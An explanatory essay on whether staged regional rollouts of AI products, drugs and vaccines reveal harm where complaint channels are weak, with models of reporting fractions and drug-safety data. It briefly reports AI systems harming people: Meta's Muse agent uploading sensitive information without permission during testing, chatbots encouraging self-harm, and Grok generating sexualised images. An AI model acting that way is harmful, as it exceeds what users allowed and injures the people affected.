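# Do staged regional rollouts detect harm where complaint channels are weak?

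## How staged regional rollouts are supposed to reveal harm

In a staged regional rollout, an organization launches a product in some regions first, called its early markets, and decides later whether to offer it in others. Companies launch apps, subscription plans and AI systems this way, and health ministries introduce vaccines this way. Starting small is partly a safety measure. If the product harms people, it harms fewer of them, and the organization can learn of the harm and stop the rollout.

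A staged rollout reveals harm only if news of the harm reaches the people who decide on expansion. Much of this news comes through complaint channels, meaning any route by which an affected person or a witness can report harm, such as a web form, hotline, clinic, regulator, journalist or court. Some early markets have few such routes. The government may pressure the press, the courts may be slow or expensive, and the company may employ nobody who reads the local language. Such a market may produce few complaints whether or not the product is safe.

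### Two practices that look similar

In AI, "staged release" often means something other than a regional rollout. In 2019 OpenAI published its text-generating model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news or impersonate others in email. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists "minimal evidence of misuse so far" among the grounds for publishing the two largest. OpenAI released each size worldwide at once and could not take one back after people had downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that runs a product on its own servers can switch it off in one country.

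The reasoning behind the pause is much the same, though. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to release AI systems, says the pause is for monitoring for malicious use and researching potential harms, and that substantial research takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A leak can cut the pause short, as when the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its maker had opened access to a hosted version.

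Software companies also try out changes on a random share of their users, say one in a hundred, wherever they live. Because the choice is random, users with and without the change are otherwise alike, so a large difference in crashes or cancelled accounts almost certainly comes from the change. Engineers can have the system restore the old version automatically when errors pass a set level. This method works well for anything the servers record, but poorly for harm that happens away from the screen or appears only when many people in one place have the product, such as a flood of convincing scam messages in one language.

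When a product is released to a whole region, newspapers, regulators and courts there may pick up harm that doesn't appear in server data. But regions differ in many ways besides the product. To tell whether the product caused a rise in some harm, an observer needs to compare the region with a similar one without the product, observed in the same way over the same period.

### How AI products reach countries in order

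The clearest recent example is the rollout of group chats in ChatGPT, which let several people talk with the chatbot together. OpenAI opened them to users in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), it called this a pilot and expected early feedback to inform how it would expand. Seven days later, it added a note that the feedback had been "positive" and that logged-in users everywhere would get group chats over the coming days. The rollout had early markets, a period of observation and a decision, but the announcement did not specify a level of harm that would have halted the expansion. A week is also very short compared with the times in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

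Other launches move more slowly and carry more risk. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse in the United States, an agent that can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) described a product "built to work for billions of people worldwide" but did not explain why it launched in the United States first. Canada followed on 18 September, as Blake reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (2026). Three weeks later, some users in India could see the Muse icon in Instagram, but tapping it led only to a message that the app was not available in their country, as Kapoor reported in *Meta Muse not available in India* (2026). Muse reached the European Union on 7 December, the date of Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

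Google took a different path with Gemini in Chrome, a browser assistant that summarises pages and drafts emails. After the US launch, Google released it in Canada, India and New Zealand in March 2026, and a month later in Australia, Indonesia, Japan and other countries in Asia and the Pacific. 9to5Google's *Gemini in Chrome rolling out to Latin America, Africa, & Middle East* reports the next expansion, which left Europe as the one large gap. *Google brings Gemini in Chrome to UK users* (Moon, 2026) dates the UK release to 14 July, so people in much of Africa and the Middle East had the assistant before people in Britain did. Google plainly did not set this order by ranking countries on how easily their residents can complain.

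In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a subscription costing 399 rupees a month (less than five dollars), only in India, a lower-income market. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Go plan arrives in India only for under $5*, Nick Turley, who ran the product, gave two reasons: users had asked for a more affordable ChatGPT, and OpenAI would "learn from feedback before expanding to other countries". India was also the company's second-largest market. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Go is now free in India* adds another explanation, that technology companies often use India as a testbed because of its huge population, much of it online mainly by phone.

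Paid subscriptions in India more than doubled within a month, and ChatGPT Go had reached 89 countries, including Afghanistan, Egypt and Madagascar, by the time Inc42 published *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India*. OpenAI took the plan worldwide on 16 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "strong adoption" and regular everyday use as the grounds and does not mention harm. Go was a lower price for a chatbot that Indians could already use, so it mostly raised exposure (the number of users, doses or uses in which harm could have occurred) and brought few new kinds of risk. But adoption figures also measure exposure. They show that a product has had more chances to hurt someone, not how often it did.

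### From a harm to a decision to stop

A dispute over a software bill in Australia illustrates every step between a harm and a decision. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft announced that it was adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to the home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The six early markets were Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. In Australia the price of the Personal plan rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars a year. Twelve months later the consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Microsoft.

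ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was available at the old price, but it appeared only after a subscriber had started to cancel. The loss is modest and comes more from the sales message than from the AI, but a more serious harm would still have to come to light the same way.

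The person harmed first has to notice the harm. The ACCC gives the example of a subscriber whose plan renewed in April 2025. That subscriber could see the extra 50 dollars on the bill, but the actual harm was that they could not see the cheaper plan they might have kept. AI agents will cause many losses of this sort. Just before Muse's release, Meta employees testing it reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to internal posts that Reuters saw and NDTV described. Those employees were looking for faults. Muse keeps a record of its actions for the user, but an ordinary customer has to open the record and understand it.

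The person must next connect the harm to the product. This was easy for the Australian subscriber because an email had announced the new AI features together with the new price. It is much harder for someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice two months ago, and harder still for a bystander who never used the product.

The person must then find a channel in a language they use. Australians could contact the ACCC's Infocentre in English, and they compared their experiences on Reddit. A customer who reads only Thai will probably give up when faced with an English form. The person must also dare to report. An Australian who complains about a software bill loses only time, but a worker whose employer insists on the product, or a citizen whose government promotes it, may have a lot to lose.

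Someone then has to read the report and count it with others like it, because a single complaint about a hidden plan could come from one confused customer. The ACCC drew on "a significant number of consumer reports" and on online forums. It calls the information from consumers "critical" to alerting it, particularly because subscribers had come across the Classic plan while cancelling, which would have been hard to discover from outside the company any other way.

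Finally, someone has to act. *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* (2025), by Consumer NZ journalist Gelling, reports that Consumer NZ complained about the same practice in New Zealand and the Commerce Commission chose not to investigate. The ACCC did act, but Microsoft had rolled out the Copilot integration worldwide in January 2025, some nine months before the lawsuit. Part of the delay arose because existing subscribers paid the new price only at their next renewal. If annual renewals fall evenly over the year, about one annual subscriber in twelve started paying the new price each month, so most had not yet paid it when the worldwide rollout began. Even a country with an alert regulator and confident consumers could hardly have given a warning in time.

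The reporting fraction is the share of harmful events that produce a report reaching those who decide on expansion. For a report to count, someone must notice the harm, link it to the product, find a channel and dare to use it, and then the report must be read and counted. If half of the remaining cases drop out at each of these six steps, fewer than two in a hundred reach the decision makers. Nobody knows the true shares for most products, and they surely differ by step and place. Few reports from an early market are stronger evidence of safety when both the reporting fraction and the exposure are high.

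### Waiting for reports and going to look

The Infocentre calls are an example of passive reporting, which means waiting for people to report harm of their own accord. Passive reporting is cheap, covers everyone in principle, and can turn up problems nobody had thought of, but it depends on every step of the chain working.

Active surveillance means looking for harm on a fixed plan, whether or not anyone complains. Microsoft could have telephoned 500 randomly chosen subscribers in each early market a week after renewal and asked whether they knew of the Classic plan. Subscribers would not have had to find a complaint form or work up the courage to use it, and answers from Thailand would have counted as much as those from Australia. This method can still miss harm, because people may hide things from a caller, and the caller asks only about harms that someone has already thought of.

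Medicine has used both methods the longest and supplies much of the vocabulary. An adverse event is a bad health event after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. A stroke the week after a vaccination is an adverse event even if it would have happened anyway. A safety signal is information suggesting a possible harm that needs investigation, such as more strokes than usual among vaccinated people. A sentinel site is a clinic, hospital or partner chosen and equipped to record every relevant event in its area. A few well-staffed sites can stand in for a country that could not record everything everywhere. AI has little of this so far, though it does have incident databases, which are public collections of reported harms from AI systems. Many of their entries come from news stories, so they are a form of passive reporting that also depends on a journalist covering the harm.

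### Three ways the method can fail

A product may harm people in an early market with weak complaint channels without the company receiving any warning before it expands. The risk is greatest when the company treats a lack of complaints as a sign of safety, or relies on feedback from the customers who find it easiest to write in. Access to complaint channels also varies within a country, so one should be careful about calling a whole country's channels weak. India has a large press and busy courts, and a lawyer in Delhi can easily draw attention to a problem, but a farm labourer who speaks Bhojpuri and shares a phone has almost no way to do so. Active surveillance, better complaint channels and a longer wait before expansion can all help.

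A rollout that starts where complaint channels are strong can still miss harms that exist only in later markets. When Google took Gemini in Chrome to India, New Zealand and Canada, it also added more than 50 languages, including Hindi (D'Silva, *Expanding Chrome’s AI experiences to India, New Zealand and Canada*, 2026). The earlier US launch could not have revealed a mistranslated warning in a language the product did not yet support. The same fault can also do more harm in one place than in another. Muse pays through Link, which offers free cover for lost or damaged items and no-fee returns on eligible purchases. In a country without such cover, an agent's bad purchase could leave a poor household without money for a week's food. The company therefore has to monitor each new market afresh or choose early markets that resemble the later ones.

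A company may also repair a widely known harm only where law or publicity demands it. After the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologised to Australian subscribers and offered to refund the price difference to those who switched to the Classic plan by the end of the year. The offer was "only available to subscribers in Australia who receive this email". Office Watch, a site that follows Microsoft's office software, reported that customers in the other five early markets had received a message worded similarly to the original Australian one, also without the Classic option. Digital Watch's *ACCC lawsuit triggers Microsoft’s rethink and apology on Copilot subscription communications* reported that the company had begun contacting subscribers in New Zealand as well, and that it was unclear whether Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand would get the same. The Australian lawsuit seems to have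 helped New Zealanders, whose own regulator had declined to investigate.

Something similar happened with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, after it produced sexualised images of women and children. Some governments responded with bans and warnings, as Kurtenbach reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). X then announced restrictions on editing photographs and said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. By then X knew about the harm in every country. The block also depends on the user's location, so a woman whose country bans such images can still appear in one made by someone in a country that allows them.

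## What silence proves when few harms are reported

When a company hears of no harm in an early market, how reassured it should be depends on three numbers: how many people use the product (N), what share of them it harms (the harm rate, r), and what share of those harms the decision makers hear about (the reporting fraction, p). The company knows N, wants to know r, and usually has to guess p.

The expected number of reports is the product of the three, Nrp. Suppose a product has 2 million users in each of two countries and harms 1 in 50,000 of them, or 40 people per country. In country A, 10% of harms lead to a report, so the company should expect 4 reports. In country B, only 0.1% of harms lead to a report, so the company should expect 0.04 reports, or an average of one for every 25 rollouts of this size.

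The actual number of reports varies by chance. Each user has a chance rp of being harmed and producing a report. If users act independently, the chance that none of them produces a report is (1 − rp)^N, which is very close to e^(−Nrp) when rp is small (e is about 2.718). The chance of receiving no reports is about 2% in country A and 96% in country B, although the product hurts just as many people in both. For a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, the company would need 1.5 million users in A and 150 million in B.

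One report is often too little to act on. A company that starts an inquiry only at the third complaint would start one in about 76% of rollouts in country A and about one in 100,000 in country B. Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, built a model of this kind for new drugs. They included the background rate of the illness, because a few reports of something as common as headaches look like coincidence. They found that the chance of receiving any report and the chance of concluding that the drug was to blame were both generally low. They concluded that when voluntary reports do reveal a new risk, the link between drug and illness is probably strong.

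### The highest harm rate that fits the silence

A company that has received no reports can calculate which harm rates would make that silence unlikely. By convention, statisticians set the threshold at a 5% chance. The chance of silence is exp(−Nrp), which is about 5% when Nrp is 3, so the 95% upper bound on the harm rate r is about 3/(Np). At any higher rate, the company would have had a better than 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

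Doctors know a simpler version as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who boasted of having no complications. After n operations without a given complication, its risk may still be as high as 3/n, so a surgeon with 300 clean operations can rule out only risks above 1 in 100. Surgeons see most of their patients again, so they can count nearly all of them in n. A company should count only the users who would have produced a report if harmed, or Np, which is 200,000 people in country A and 2,000 in country B. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a population is much better evidence than hearing of none from 10%.

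Silence thus bounds the harm rate at about 1 in 67,000 in A and 1 in 667 in B. The true rate in the example is 1 in 50,000, so the bound for A is too low. The method gives a bound that is too low in at most 5% of rollouts, and silence in A is one of those cases, since a product this harmful would produce no reports there only 2% of the time. The bound for B is correct but almost useless, because it allows for up to 3,000 injured people among the 2 million users, 75 times the real number.

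How long people have used the product also matters. When a study finds no harm from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The pilot of group chats in ChatGPT lasted a week, so no one had used the feature long enough to reveal a harm that takes a month to develop.

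### What to believe after hearing nothing

The upper bound leaves out what the company believed before the rollout. Suppose it thought the product was equally likely to harm 1 user in 50,000 or nobody. Imagine 100 products of each kind. In country A, about 2 of the harmful products and all 100 harmless ones would draw no reports. Only 2 of those 102 products are harmful, so after seeing no reports, the company should lower its estimated chance of harm from 50% to about 2%. In country B, 96 harmful products and all 100 harmless ones would draw no reports, so the company should lower its estimate only to about 49%.

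In practice the company may not know what fraction of harms are reported in a country. If it gives equal odds to 10% and 0.1%, it should put the probability of harm at 33% after receiving no reports. Using the average fraction, about 5%, would give 12%, which is much too low because it ignores that silence is itself a sign of a low reporting fraction.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which deals with events nobody has yet observed, warns that a cautious upper bound may backfire when it goes into a further calculation. Some people are uneasy about using starting beliefs instead, because two honest analysts can choose different ones and an upper bound looks more objective. But a company that took 1 in 667 as its forecast for country B would expect 3,000 injuries and cancel the launch, even if years of testing had shown the product to be safe. It would do better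 to write down what it believes from testing and from similar products, then adjust that for the silence. In country B the adjustment will be tiny, so the decision will rest almost entirely on the earlier evidence.

### Working out a reporting fraction from two counts

All of this depends on p, which we can work out for some harms by comparing a careful count with the number of reports. Iopromide, a liquid that doctors inject to make blood vessels and organs show up on X-ray scans, sometimes causes allergic-type reactions. *Does the risk of hypersensitivity reactions to iopromide differ by sex* (Endrikat, Ullmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled four studies by Bayer, the drug's maker, in which trained investigators recorded reactions according to a fixed plan. They found 905 reactions among 146,649 patients (0.62%). Bayer's safety database, which relies mostly on passive reporting, held 17,841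 cases from about 119 million injections (0.015%).

If the real risk was the same in both groups, the reports covered about 2.4% of the reactions. At that rate, we would expect about one report from the example product's 2 million users. The chance of receiving no reports would be 38%, and receiving none would lower the probability of harm from 50% to 27%.

The 2.4% is a rough figure because the two counts differ in more than collection method. The studies used a strict definition of a typical reaction, while the database search used a broader set of diagnoses. People tend to report severe reactions and leave out mild ones, so the fraction reported is probably higher for severe reactions. Bayer estimated the number of injections from sales, and some patients had several. Some cases appear in both counts because serious reactions in the studies also went into the database, though they make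 up at most about 5% of it.

The method also fails in small groups. The studies found no reactions among 298 patients in Egypt, yet the company had 41 reports from that country. By the rule of three, the true risk in Egypt could be as high as 1%, so the studies can't be used to estimate what share of Egyptian reactions were reported. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán et al., 2022) makes the same kind of comparison for two eye medicines, using reactions per 10,000 daily doses. Few AI companies could make this comparison today, because they would first need a careful count of some harm.

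### One product, many reporting fractions

The formula treats p as a single number, but p varies widely between harms even within one country. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) examines nine US consumer protection cases in which the authorities had obtained the company's customer records. It compares the number of victims with the number of complaints to government agencies and the Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that handle complaints about firms. In five cases the victims had typically lost between $30 and $110, and between 0.35 and 7.3 in every thousand complained. In the other four they had lost about $500 or more, and between 28 and 144 in every thousand complained.

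Americans have plenty of places to complain, but in three of the nine cases the fraction was below the 0.1% assumed for imaginary country B. A country with strong complaint channels for large losses can still have almost no effective channels for small ones.

Severe harms are more likely to be reported, but reporting is not guaranteed. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off, reached the national reporting programme. People can also report harms less often when they are familiar. In *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021) estimated that staff at a French hospital reported about 13% of drug-induced kidney injuries, although French law requires health workers to report serious reactions. The share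 was about 30% for antibiotics but low for diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water, probably because doctors already know that these can strain the kidneys. An AI company's users could similarly fail to report errors they have come to expect.

Delayed, diffuse and common harms have the lowest fractions, because hardly anyone blames them on the product. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, gives growing dependency and subtle persuasion as examples of harms that rarely produce a single event to report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot see the pattern. As p approaches zero, the bound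 3/(Np) grows without limit, so silence about such harms proves nothing, however many people use the product.

Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's published figures to other chatbots and estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users. They found three individual US cases for that year in the OECD's news-based incident database, after removing duplicates and general articles. Such conversations rarely enter a database unless someone is physically hurt afterwards. The 4 million is a rough estimate, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would have missed almost all of these conversations.

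### When reports come together

The formula also assumes that each harmed person decides independently whether to report. Real reports tend to come in bunches, as when a news story about an injury prompts people who recognise their own to write in. Suppose that in country A the reports arrive only in groups of four, each set off by one story. The company should still expect four reports on average, but that now means one group, so the chance of hearing nothing rises from 2% to 37%. Both the reports and their absence are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if people reported independently.

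Journalists can also expose harm when the people affected don't complain. Suppose that when 40 people in country B are hurt, there is a 30% chance that a reporter finds out and publishes. The chance of silence then falls from 96% to 67%, so silence lowers a 50% belief in harm to 40% instead of 49%. This improvement is modest, and it disappears if editors are afraid to print the story. Where the press is free and active, a company should not estimate p from individual complaints alone.

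Totals are also hard to interpret when a single entry covers many cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched another public collection, the AI Incident Database, for the same self-harm conversations, their count rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. Without that statement, the database would have had almost no record of those conversations.

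### Why comparing complaints helps only partly

When p is unknown, drug-safety analysts can look at what people complain about as well as how many complain. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints about an AI agent, 30 of them about payments the user never approved. For its other apps, 50 of 1,000 complaints are about such payments. Relative to other complaints, payment complaints are about eight times as common for the agent (30/70 compared with 50/950), which is a good reason to investigate.

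If people in that country complain about everything half as often, all four numbers halve and the ratio stays the same. Embarrassment about losing money doesn't change the ratio either, if it is equally strong for every app. But reluctance to report one particular harm from one product does distort it. Users may blame themselves when an agent they instructed buys the wrong thing, but blame the shop when an ordinary app does. In *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert-Bitter, Begaud and colleagues raise this objection to comparing two drugs by their reports, since the share of cases that go unreported may differ between the drugs.

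Reporting systems can miss most of the cases they are meant to collect. According to *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, only 27.5% of the cases of this nerve disorder after vaccination in the Spanish region of Valencia reached the regional safety centre. The share varied widely by vaccine type, perhaps because some types had already alarmed the public by causing rare blood clots.

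Comparing a country with itself over time has a similar weakness, because it cancels out only biases that stay constant, and public attention changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that reports of AI incidents rise when AI is in the news and may fall as it becomes routine. A drop in complaints during the second month of a rollout may therefore mean only that the novelty has worn off. All these comparisons also require complaints, and in country B, where the company expects 0.04 reports, there will usually be none.

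### Ways to measure the fraction

The simplest way to estimate what fraction of harmed people complain is to ask them. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, drew on three US surveys of fraud victims. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, and 30% had complained to the seller or manufacturer, but only 4.8% had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. The fraction therefore depends on who makes the decision, since a company that reads the complaints it receives may hear from six times as many victims as the authorities do. The share who complained to the authorities also varied with the type of fraud, from under 1% for useless weight-loss products to about 20% for debt-relief fraud.

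Surveys can't count people who never noticed the harm, and they work badly for rare harms. To find even 100 victims of the product in the example, a company would have to interview 5 million users. It can instead survey users about a more common problem, such as a wrong charge, and ask those affected whether they complained. The result shows whether the channel works at all, though the share of people who report a rare injury may be quite different.

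#### Counting repeat reports

When several people can see the same problem, repeat reports show how readily people report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, applied this idea to calls about damaged street trees in New York. A neighbourhood with few calls may have healthy trees or residents who rarely call, and the number of trees reported does not show which. But the first call about a tree proves that the problem exists, so the researchers can count further calls from then until an inspector arrives.

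Suppose that 100 fallen trees each wait 10 days for an inspector after the first call, and that residents make 50 more calls about them in that time. That is 50 calls in 1,000 tree-days, or one call per tree every 20 days. This rate excludes the first calls because every tree in the data has one by definition. If calls arrive at a steady rate, a tree that lies in the street for 30 days has a 78% chance of being reported at least once, and one that neighbours clear after two days has about a 10% chance.

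Liu and colleagues estimated that a typical hazardous tree waits 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to sewers and pavements, which is often underground, the estimated waits were 111 and 221 days. They checked the method using storms for which they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

The method requires people to report independently, so it suits potholes better than bed bugs or food poisoning, where the few people affected are likely to talk to each other. For an AI product, it might work for a fraudulent advertisement that thousands of users see, but not for bad advice in a private chat.

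#### Comparing two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture takes its name from ecologists who mark some animals, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch. Huang, Chen and colleagues used it in *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women* (2011) to estimate how many miscarriages had followed swine flu vaccination in Taiwan, whether or not the vaccine caused them. People had reported 16 to the passive system. A database linking vaccinations to medical records held 135, and 6 were in both.

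The database contained 6 of the 16 reported cases, or 37.5%. If it contained the same share of all cases, the total was 135 / 0.375 = 360. A standard correction for small numbers, (16 + 1) × (135 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1, lowers this estimate to 329. The 16 reports therefore covered about 5% of the miscarriages, with a 95% range of 3% to 8%.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Severe cases often appear on both, which makes the overlap too large, the estimated total too small and the reporting fraction too high. This may have happened in Taiwan. At the country's usual rate, the 14,474 vaccinated women would have had about 1,850 miscarriages over their whole pregnancies. Many had the vaccine after the early weeks, when most miscarriages happen, so we would expect fewer. But the estimated total is far enough below 1,850 to suggest that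 both lists missed many of the same women, in which case the true fraction was below 5%. The risk of this error is greater in a country with weak complaint channels, where a person who can't reach a hotline may not reach a clinic either.

#### Sending test complaints

A company can also test part of the chain by planting complaints. It could ask local testers to submit 50 invented complaints through the ordinary forms and phone lines, in the languages its users speak, and count how many reach the team deciding on expansion. If 10 arrive, the reporting fraction for real harms sent the same way is probably no higher than about 20%. It will usually be much lower, because the testers know what went wrong, where to complain and that nobody will punish them. If none arrives, the channel could still deliver up to 6% of complaints, by the rule of three.

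The staff who handle complaints should not know which ones are planted, or they will treat those with unusual care. The company also has to keep a private list of the planted complaints so it can remove them from the safety figures.

Counting ordinary complaints is an easier way to check whether a complaint channel works. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* used the total number of reports per dose, most of them about minor reactions, to judge whether each country's safety system was working. If 2 million users in an early market have sent no complaints about passwords, prices or slow replies, the company has no reason to think it would have heard about an injury.

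## The same drug or trial, reported differently in different countries

Medicines are a good test of how much reporting varies between countries, because people in dozens of countries may take the same pill. National drug-safety centres collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, pharmacists, patients and drug companies. More than 160 countries share these reports through VigiBase, a database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization (WHO).

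VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) excluded reports on COVID-19 vaccines and found that 43.7% of the rest came from the WHO's Region of the Americas, 26.7% from its European Region and 1.6% from its African Region. The African Region leaves out Egypt, Morocco and a few other African countries, but it still has somewhat more people than the Americas, so the Americas produced about 30 times as many reports per person. With COVID-19 vaccine reports included, the African share was about 1.1% in October 2023, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*.

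### Reports per million people

Reporting rates differ widely between countries on the same continent. *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program*, a study from Tanzania, gives VigiBase rates for 2015. Cape Verde sent 165 reports per million people, Namibia 119, Eritrea 104, Kenya 39, Tunisia 32 and Tanzania 1.68. The Uppsala centre asks every country for at least 200 reports per million people a year. Cape Verde's rate was about a hundred times Tanzania's, a gap as large as the one between the reporting fractions of the imaginary countries A and B.

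But the rate per million inhabitants depends on how much medicine people take and how often it harms them, as well as on the share of harm that gets reported. Cape Verdeans may well take more medicine than Tanzanians, but hardly a hundred times as much. Tanzania's rate also rose from 2 per million in 2018 to 85 in 2019, after a programme to encourage reporting, and its medicines cannot have become forty times as harmful in a year. Most of the gap between the two countries must have come from differences in reporting.

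Richer countries generally report more suspected adverse drug reactions. In a University of Helsinki master's thesis, *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, Dhakal (2025) compared countries' reporting rates from 2010 to 2022 with an inequality-adjusted United Nations index of health, education and income. The index accounted for a little under half of the variation in reporting rates. An older study that Dhakal cites found 3 to 613 reports per million people a year in high-income countries and 0 to 21 in low-income ones, so some rich countries reported less than some poor ones.

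Eritrea is an exception to the usual pattern. It is poor and has no independent press, yet by August 2022 it had supplied 7.9% of the African Region's drug-reaction reports, compared with 11.5% from Nigeria, which has dozens of times as many people. Clinics can send these reports to the national drug-safety centre without help from newspapers or courts, so a country's press freedom is a poor guide to how well it reports drug reactions. Nor does good drug reporting tell us much about whether anyone would hear about harm from a chatbot, because no clinic is watching for it.

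The ranking of regions can also change with the product. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* counted the countries and territories that met a WHO indicator for reporting serious events after vaccination. In the African Region, 3 met it in 2020, 28 in 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines arrived, and 22 in 2022. The 2022 figure was 47% of the region's countries and territories, compared with 32% in the Americas. In Egypt, which the WHO places in another region, reports have risen more steadily. Its medicines regulator, the EDA, received 13,012 reports on suspected drugs in 2021 and 39,767 in 2025, or roughly 350 per million people. Any reporting rate more than a few years old may be badly out of date.

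#### What the reports contain

Dhakal found that about 26% of reports from the least developed group of countries described serious reactions, compared with 40% from the most developed group. Countries classify seriousness differently, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that weak channels lose only trivial cases, which would raise the share of serious reports.

Patients and other consumers wrote 47% of the reports from the most developed countries and 14% of those from the least developed, where doctors and pharmacists wrote two-thirds. This is probably why reports from the least developed countries were complete far more often. But a patient there who never sees a doctor is very unlikely to appear in the data.

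A high count can be misleading too. Reporting rates in Saudi Arabia range from 321 per 100,000 people in the Riyadh region, which contains the capital, to 8,446 in Tabuk, a 26-fold difference under one drug regulator and legal system (SFDA, 2026). In the Mecca region, only 441 of about 110,500 reports described serious reactions. Such a large total shows that staff are filing reports, but it is weak evidence that they would catch a rare and dangerous reaction.

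### When the number of doses is known

Malaria medicines allow a closer comparison because health programmes count the treatments they hand out. *Assessment of global reporting of adverse drug reactions for anti-malarials* (Kuemmerle, Dodoo and colleagues, 2011) examined 21,312 reports that reached VigiBase between 1968 and 2008. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 86% of the world's malaria cases but sent less than 2% of the reports.

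Reporting rates were even lower for artemisinin-based combinations, which became the standard treatment during the 2000s. National programmes distributed about 240 million treatments from 2004 to 2008. By the end of 2008, VigiBase had received 60 reports about these drugs, or one for every 4 million treatments. At least 37 of the 60 came from Ghana in a single year. If one treatment in a thousand caused a reaction worth reporting, about 0.025% of those reactions were reported, a quarter of the fraction in imaginary country B.

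Some of the difference between continents reflects how people use the drugs. Travellers from rich countries mostly take malaria drugs while healthy, to prevent the disease, so if they become dizzy they will suspect the pills. When a feverish child vomits after treatment, the parents will probably blame the malaria. Many African patients also buy their medicine from a shop and take it without supervision. For much of the 1990s, only three sub-Saharan countries belonged to the WHO reporting programme.

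Reporting on medicines for drug-resistant tuberculosis shows the opposite pattern. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* (Duga, Salvo and colleagues, 2023) analysed 7,474 reports from 2018 to 2020. India supplied 67.5% of them, South Africa 5.9% and Eswatini, a country of little more than a million people, 4.1%. These countries have many of the patients, but Africa also had many of the malaria patients and sent few reports. The difference is probably due to the care, since treatment for resistant tuberculosis lasts for months and the WHO advises clinics to watch closely for side effects. The researchers also had to discard reports that lacked dates or other details, which may have favoured countries where health workers fill in the whole form. Even so, a country that sends few reports about one medicine may send many about another.

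### Drugs that one country withdraws and another keeps

Withdrawing a drug is the medical equivalent of halting a rollout. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers 462 drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of suspected harm, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in only one country each.

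The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was 6 years, or 3 years for drugs launched after 1960. First reports came sooner for newer drugs, but quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals. Much of the delay therefore came after the first report. Case reports still mattered, because they were the best evidence available before the first withdrawal for 71% of the drugs.

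Africa had significantly fewer withdrawals per country than any other continent. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, the researchers counted 63 drugs withdrawn somewhere in Africa's 54 countries and 309 somewhere in Europe's 50, or 1.17 and 6.18 drugs per country. This measure is crude because it counts a drug once per continent, however many countries there withdrew it. South America withdrew 65 drugs, almost the same number as Africa, but its rate is 5.42 because it has only 12 countries. The comparison between Africa and Europe is more convincing because they have similar numbers of countries.

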